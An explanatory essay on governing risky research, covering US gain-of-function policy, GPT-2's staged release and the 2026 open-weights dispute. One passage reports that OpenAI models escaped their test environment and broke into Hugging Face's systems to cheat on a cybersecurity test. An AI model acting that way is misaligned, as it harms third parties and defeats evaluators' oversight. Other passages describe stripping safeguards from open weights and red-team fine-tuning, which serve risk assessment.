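NIH announced on 18 June 2025 how it would carry out the order. It would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research. It would accept no requests for exceptions.

NIH then had to decide which projects met the definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed candidates and removed those they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had acted "inappropriately" by making that judgement themselves, and that a final decision on each project would come later, under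 the new policy.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted more than 40 suspended awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The group cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list, though NIH's reviewers considered them safe. In its statement, NIH defended the decision by saying that staff had no authority to shorten the list, which is consistent with the report.

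Most of the suspended projects on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. A laboratory that studies resistance may well produce resistant bacteria, so such work plausibly fitted the order's wording. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics, so specialists do not normally regard it as a likely source of a dangerous laboratory outbreak.

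Treatment Action Group opposed the suspensions from the start, but its count agrees closely with later reporting. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from *Science*, gives a total of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others did not use pathogens directly but studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses.

### A proposal under the 2026 policy

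Earlier policies sent risky proposals for extra review. The United States Government policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal money outright for some of them, which NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the first explicit prohibition. It applies to research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes:

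- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use);
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing the species or tissues it infects;
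- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes nearly match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but that policy covered those experiments only if they involved one of 15 agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

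Suppose a university biologist wants a federal grant to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug. Before applying, the biologist must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. Dangerous gain-of-function research cannot get the grant. If the project might be dangerous gain-of-function research, the biologist and a university review committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official certifies the application.

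The funding agency then checks the biologist's answer and can overrule it. If the agency wants to fund a project in the "potential" category, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so they will not produce a prohibited outcome. Both go to a new independent review body, which serves the whole government and has members from fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The review body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 for some urgent projects, and the agency then makes the funding decision.

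The body is independent of the agency that wants to fund the project, but not of the government, because the funding agencies set it up and officials can sit on it. The government must publish the members' names, which the health department did not do under the 2017 framework. The body also publishes an annual report and may audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers have declared harmless.

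Once work begins, the university committee reviews it at least once a year. If an experiment appears to have become dangerous research, the biologist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funds for up to five years. These penalties also apply if they fail to recognise dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. New grants must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a university for fraud over a false declaration.

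The paragraph on publication is milder. Apart from advising journals, it only requires authors to describe their precautions and the work's review status in their cover letter if a journal asks. On the policy's web page, the United States Government says it does not intend to impede publication. But the plan a researcher agrees to before getting the grant can limit information sharing and require the researcher to warn publishers before submitting a paper. An agency can therefore settle some questions about a manuscript years before it is written.

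The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120. NIH is working to the shorter deadline. Counting from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made restarting suspended projects depend on both the guidance and the review body.

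In late November, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. It described the flagged projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements, and did not mention the review body. By then, NIH's "temporary" pause had held up projects for about sixteen months.

### Objections to the wording

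Lipsitch, now at Stanford, still wants stricter controls, but he thinks agencies could implement the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as he put it in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall said the government meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. According to 虎嗅网, both fear that uncertainty will hold back studies that carry almost no risk.

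The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight in principle, but ASM (2026) called the line between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research ambiguous. The policy's wording supports this criticism. It prohibits research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but allows research that "could potentially" lead to one to go to review. It explains "could potentially" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts, but gives no threshold for "substantial", even though that threshold determines whether a project is denied funding or may still get a grant.

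The policy is unclear on other points. Its opening section rules out the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", but a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of work that contributes to medicines and vaccines. Under the definitions, a risk mitigation plan cannot be used to allow "potential" dangerous research, yet the policy elsewhere permits such research after review. Agencies may clear this up in their guidance. Until they do, a cautious university has good reason to turn down anything doubtful, since a mistake could cost it five years of funding, while a less cautious one could declare a borderline project harmless and hope to avoid the audit.

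Gronvall also pointed out that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict what it will produce. Any review before the experiment can therefore judge a proposal to make a virus more transmissible, but may miss a project that does so by accident. The duty to stop and report is meant to catch such cases, but by the time it applies, the altered organism may already exist.

Some critics doubt that more review is the right remedy. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research on disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight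 committee would fill. The obvious answer is that agencies used to judge their own grants, which is a reason for an independent body but doesn't justify such a broad ban.

### Research without federal money

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a virus made by combining parts of two variants of SARS-CoV-2. Genetic Literacy Project's *Debate erupts over necessity of ‘risky’ viral research* describes the argument that followed over whether scientists must tell agencies such as NIH about risky experiments that the agencies did not fund. The NSABB was then reviewing the rules. Board member Karmella Haynes thought everyone would agree that a broadly applicable policy was ideal, but said how to enforce one was "beyond our charge", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

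The 2026 policy partly addresses this. A university that receives federal life-science money must now check all its life-science research, whoever funds it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. The policy does not forbid the university to carry out such projects with private money. A company or foundation laboratory that receives no federal funds does not even have to report them. The government "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of later federal funding, but this matters little to an organisation that never plans to apply.

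The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and has left a working group to consider the options. Some existing law already applies to private laboratories. Anyone in the United States who holds certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and needs approval for a few kinds of experiment with them. But that law, like the 2012 policy, covers only the agents on a list.

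Canada regulates laboratories rather than grants. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, a laboratory generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with pathogens that cause human disease, however it is funded. Research organisations must also submit a plan for identifying and managing biosafety and biosecurity risks, including dual-use risks. The Canadian rules therefore cover most of the privately funded work that American policy misses. However, a Canadian licence covers types of work with classes of pathogen, so it does not give the government the same routine opportunity to examine each new experiment that American agencies have when a scientist applies for a grant.

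## GPT-2: releasing a model in stages

OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, needed neither a federal grant nor a licence to build GPT-2, so no outside body had occasion to review the project before it began. The company announced the finished model on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*.

GPT-2 can continue any text a user gives it by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. The model produced a nine-paragraph news article from two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes. But it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and OpenAI estimated that only about half of its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar subjects.

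OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would let people produce in bulk the fake news and abusive posts they already wrote by hand, and would also help them send spam and impersonate others. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, and withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other groups could build an equivalent, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss what to release, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long done.

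The NSABB had wanted the bird flu papers to report their conclusions and omit their methods. OpenAI did nearly the opposite, describing its method in outline and withholding the trained model. This made sense for a model because a reader of the paper would need data, skill and a large computing budget to rebuild it, while anyone who downloaded the weights could use them at once.

### How the stages worked

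In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced that it would use staged release and share the larger versions early with selected partners. Staged release meant publishing a family of models from weakest to strongest, with a gap after each one so that people could study it and OpenAI could decide about the next one.

| 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | Released with it |
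|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 24% | Sample outputs from all four versions, some training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 52% | A report on social effects and a model-sharing contract |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

A model's size is its number of parameters, most of which are weights. OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

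*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched for misuse between the stages. Irene Solaiman, who later set out the six levels of access to AI systems, worked at the company at the time. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, looking for signs that anyone was building tools from the published versions. They expected to notice amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, but not state agencies and other well-funded groups, which seldom discuss their plans in public.

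Four research institutions got early access to the larger versions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect GPT-2's output. OpenAI gave partners the model itself under a contract, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both.

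The contract barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially, and required them to report on their research every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Partners therefore accepted a binding review of their manuscripts, which the NSABB had no power to impose on Fouchier or Kawaoka. OpenAI was reviewing research on its own product, although the limit to safety grounds gave partners some protection.

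OpenAI was vaguer about what would stop the next stage. Before the May release, it considered how easily different people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others might publish an equivalent, what uses it had seen, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It never said how much misuse would be enough to stop the release. A bad result also couldn't have reversed an earlier stage, because people had already downloaded those weights.

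### What OpenAI found

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had found people discussing how GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so. Most of this discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to media coverage of the February announcement. The controversy over the bird flu papers had similarly drawn attention to the information the NSABB wanted withheld.

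It is hard to tell from these findings whether the delay was worthwhile. The absence of visible misuse could mean that holding back the full model prevented harm, or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI could also observe public misuse of only the weaker versions it had already published.

The experiments with partners were more informative. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. Stories from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, those from the 774-million version 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already do. A staged release needs this kind of evidence, but OpenAI got it by giving a few researchers early access to the full model, which did not require publishing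 the smaller versions to everyone.

Middlebury's researchers trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then write consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI released the full model despite this finding.

Detection also remained difficult. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful on a large platform. Its best detector in November was about 95% accurate. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that judged 95% of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about the accounts, such as how fast they post.

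By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. None of them had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI took as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

### Other groups' models

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who held back. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, Leahy promised to release a full-sized copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy kept it private.

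In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, instead published OpenGPT-2, a model the same size as the full GPT-2. With colleagues, they argued in *OpenGPT-2* that a delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it. They estimated that the computing, which Google supplied, cost about $50,000. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

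The students also had to reconstruct the training data, because OpenAI had not released it. Their version, OpenWebText, remained popular after the debate over GPT-2. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it was the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face from February into April 2023. Facebook used it to help train its RoBERTa model, and OpenAI built its November detector on RoBERTa, so the detector depended partly on a public substitute for the data OpenAI had withheld.

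OpenGPT-2 also borrowed much of its code from Grover, a model from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Grover writes fake news articles to match a given headline, and its developers built it to study how to detect such articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the trustworthiness of propaganda out of 3. Human-written articles scored 2.19, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42. But Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. Its accuracy fell below 81% when the model that wrote the articles was larger than the one checking them. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave little recourse against attackers who built their own.

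That conclusion supports giving access to researchers, but not necessarily to everyone. The Grover team first gave its largest version only to researchers, and published it in full some months later, after others had released large models. OpenAI's results also weakened the claim that a generator is its own best detector. RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity did. This required a large supply of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI could publish without publishing the model. Defenders would still want the weights to prepare for attackers who retrain the model, because retraining makes its output harder to detect.

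In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model and the largest language model published at that point, without staging. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues justified this by the scientific norms of openness and replication, and cited historical evidence that voluntary moratoriums are not enough to govern technologies with so many uses. Before the release they tried to imagine malicious uses and had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, review their plans. Afterwards they asked users to follow a code of conduct and to report by email how they were using the model. The outside review was an advantage over deciding entirely within the company, but the code had no legal force and malicious users were unlikely to report what they were doing.

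By November, CTRL and OpenGPT-2 were available, so withholding the full GPT-2 could protect very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the February announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics who work on language as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract the media. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reprinted complaints from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI's Jack Clark that the company was doing the "opposite of open" by spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good but that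 withholding it made it seem more impressive than it was and prevented anyone from checking.

The suspicion was reasonable, because OpenAI gained attention from its caution and outsiders could not test the model it called dangerous. But a company can seek publicity and also be worried. OpenAI admitted from the start that others could copy the work, and it later published the full model along with evidence that there had been little misuse. It would have had little reason to do either if it had only wanted to seem to own something dangerous.

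People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They appreciated the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Some engineers took a similar view. Chip Huyen of Nvidia said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staging had not been very useful, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

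### Attempts to agree on a norm

Huyen's answer fits an analysis by Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project. They had acknowledged in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) that some researchers treat openness as a fundamental value and may reject any restriction on principle. But in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), they thought most of the disagreement came from differing beliefs about facts. People disagree about whether misuse is a greater danger than the concentration of power in a few rich laboratories, whether withholding something works when others can build it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone can therefore think, as Huyen did, that withholding GPT-2 achieved little and that the practice was still worth having for later models.

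Whittlestone and Ovadya compared AI with biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk and institutions review some kinds of research before they start. They suggested that AI researchers might also assess risks at the outset, which could lead them to avoid a few dangerous projects and publish the rest freely. They acknowledged that this would be difficult because much AI research aims at general abilities with many uses. A reviewer can see the danger in a proposal to make a virus more transmissible, but a proposal to train a better language model does not include what people might do with it, such as produce fake news.

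In October 2019 Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called for shared rules on when to publish AI research. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) listed ten factors to weigh, including the likelihood, size and permanence of a harm, whether its victims would ever learn its cause, and the benefits lost by not publishing. Crootof also warned that a company could use safety as a pretext for keeping a valuable product to itself, and proposed that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons in public. This was not enough in the GPT-2 dispute, because critics could not judge OpenAI's stated reasons without the model.

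Crootof left open who should do the weighing, and suggested candidates ranging from the researchers themselves to an international organisation. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers would study the code of a smaller model and could then vote on whether to release the full model's weights. This would have given people outside a laboratory some control over what it released, but it did not become standard practice.

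The Partnership on AI began working on publication norms with OpenAI in June 2019 and published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to discuss its possible harms in their papers. It asked the leaders of research organisations to review possible harms early in a project and to praise researchers who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to consider possible harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for judging papers by their risks. The advice to review harms early is close to what the NSABB concluded in 2012. But the Partnership has no power over anyone's funding, so its recommendations were voluntary.

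NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already tried something similar. In 2020 it required papers to include a statement of their broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible harm to society. In 2021 it replaced the statement with questions in a checklist.

The checklist was still compulsory in 2025. Authors had to state whether they had discussed the negative effects of their work, and whether they had described safeguards for releasing any model or data with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they justified it. NeurIPS also had ethics reviewers look at papers that raised concerns, which is fairly close to the separate process the Partnership had recommended.

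These practices remain from the 2019 debate and apply to papers. They have the same weakness as the review of the bird flu manuscripts. By the time a paper is submitted to a conference, the model exists, and the researchers may already have posted both online. A company that releases a model on its own website does not need a conference's approval. Outside conferences, the main practice from the debate still in use in 2026 is giving selected people access to a model before everyone else.

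### From published weights to a company's service

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). Customers could use the model over the internet but did not receive its weights. Applicants at first had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI abolished in November 2021, but it still did not publish the weights. OpenAI said that the API let it cut off people who misused the model. The API also brought in revenue.

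The secure interface that OpenAI had offered its research partners in 2019 worked on the same principle. But Solaiman and colleagues had warned that year that someone would eventually build a public interface for generating text at scale, and that such easy tools could let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI's API made a powerful model easier to use in this way, though the company supervised its use.

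"Staged release" came to describe this kind of launch too. OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2, each to everyone at once. In a later launch, the model may stay the same while access expands from testers to selected customers to the public. The developer can reverse a stage by closing accounts, which OpenAI could not do with the GPT-2 weights. But outsiders can study the model only as long as the developer lets them, and they may not get a copy even at the final stage.

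The meaning of staged release had changed a great deal by June 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model. OpenAI first offered it to about 20 partners approved by the US government under an executive order, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. It did so at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had chosen its own partners and was concerned about deceptive text.

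The final stage also differed. OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to users of ChatGPT and its other services within weeks, whereas the public had waited nine months for the full GPT-2. But those users would get access to a service, while anyone could download the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and keep it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request* adds that OpenAI agreed to this preview but opposed making government previews a permanent requirement.

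## The dispute over open model weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies that other people run. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training, and they can run the model without the developer's filters.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accepts that openness has large benefits. Because the developer gives up control, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. But this loss of control also creates a risk of misuse, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

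### From the LLaMA leak to gpt-oss

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. Meta had tried managed access, which means giving something only to approved users, but this works for model weights only if every recipient keeps the file secure. Participants at the Geneva meeting on the bird flu papers had worried about the same kind of leak. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

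President Biden asked for a study of open weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. But one chapter of its report, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that rival countries could use open models in military and intelligence planning and learn from them how to build better ones.

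In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes restrictions, calls the release "a strategic shock" and complains that American policymakers have since come to see openness mainly as a cheap way for adversaries to catch up. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

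Chinese companies have dominated open-weight releases since then. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eleven key open-weight releases from December 2024 to August 2026, and all but gpt-oss are Chinese. In August 2026, Chinese open-weight models were also seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many companies' models (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

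### The quarrel of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) that within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for programming websites.

American officials responded the following week. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, meaning that it had trained its own model on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that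 even Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. There were also reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 organisations eventually signed, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Nvidia organised the letter, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people had remarked on their absence, and Anthropic did not sign.

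Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

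Masnick retorted in a headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Compulsory testing isn't a ban, but it could work like one for some open models if testers assume that people will remove the safeguards. The testers would then judge an open model on its abilities alone and might reject it, yet approve a closed model with the same dangerous abilities because its developer can filter requests and monitor users.

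According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), as of 15 October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Officials were relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases. On 21 October, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) carried a protest from China's commerce ministry.

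### The case for openness: power and scrutiny

The signatories of the July letter argued that open weights let universities, small companies and public bodies build on advanced models without depending on a few suppliers. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, says that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

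An incident in June 2026 supports the worry about dependence. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. The government later reversed its decision on one of the models, Fable 5. Customers running an open-weight model on their own computers would not have lost access.

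Open weights give some users more of this independence than others. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. A large company or a university computing centre can run such a model, but an individual will normally need to rent it from a cloud provider, which can cut off access as Anthropic did. Renters can still switch providers and keep using the same model.

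The letter also claimed that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine the models and find their faults. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides some evidence for this. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers without having to ask Z.ai. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Z.ai had reported no results for the model's safeguards, so outsiders would otherwise have known little about them.

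Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, had a more urgent need for GLM-5.2. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code because the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and did in hours what they said would usually take days.

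Hugging Face needed a model that would carry out its requests, though, and a closed provider could have offered one with lighter filters to a vetted customer. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who work on defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Selective access therefore resolves the objection only if providers grant it widely and quickly enough.

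The comparison with open-source software that the letter relied on also has a weakness. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its developers correct it and careful users install the new version. The developer of a model with weak safeguards can likewise publish a better one, but a person who wants weak safeguards will keep the old model. Amodei accepted much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

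### The case for caution: no recall

The main argument for caution is that a developer cannot take back a model once it has published it, but can still publish later if it waits. This argument doesn't assume that most open models are dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before an open release matters more, because it will have no later chance to correct a mistake.

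The best evidence comes from tests of what recent open models will do. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 also never refused when CAISI gave it tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. These tests used the models as published, so they do not measure what people could do after altering the models.

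Some people conclude that governments should ban open models that fail a safety test. In response to the objection that only lawbreakers would then have these models, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would not remove every copy, but it would push the model out of legal channels and make it less attractive.

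Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American withdrawal would make matters worse because Chinese models would take over the market. Hedlin wants the US government to fund safer open models whose safeguards users cannot easily remove.

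Each side may be right about a different kind of user. A ban on hosting a model would probably deter someone who wants an easy tool, but a foreign intelligence service or an organised criminal group needs only one copy and some computers. How much a ban would help therefore depends on which kind of user is more likely to cause the harm. Hedlin's alternative avoids this problem, but it requires safeguards that survive determined tampering, and nobody has yet shown that such safeguards work reliably.

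### The added-risk argument

Many people who would not call themselves supporters or opponents of openness ask how much a release adds to the existing risk, which they call the marginal risk. This is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model, minus the expected harm if it does not. Some harm is expected even without the release, because people already have search engines, textbooks, closed models and earlier open ones. Biologists face a similar question about counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge even if nobody had published it.

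On this view, it can be reasonable to publish a model with alarming abilities if anyone who wanted those abilities could get them elsewhere. OpenAI used this reasoning in November 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 after others had released models of similar size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) bases a system of checks on the same reasoning. A model that exceeds the best closed models would need intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only simple checks.

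The same framework admits that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because people may later train the model further.

The estimated risk of releasing an open model also depends heavily on what it is compared with. An open model six months behind the best closed one adds no risk when compared with the closed model's full abilities, but it may still give an attacker more help, because the public can use the closed model only with its filters on. Comparing the open model with earlier open models avoids this mistake but can miss risk that accumulates. Each developer can find that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published and release it, which makes it the standard for the next developer. Over many releases, these small increases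 could add up to a large risk.

Checks that become lighter the further a model falls behind the best closed models have a related fault. If the best models become dangerous enough, a much less capable model may be dangerous too. A limit on absolute danger would address both problems, and OpenAI used one alongside the comparison when it tested gpt-oss.

### Testing a model before publishing it

Developers of open models had usually tested how often the version they were about to publish refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such tests are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker will change the model first. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore made such changes themselves.

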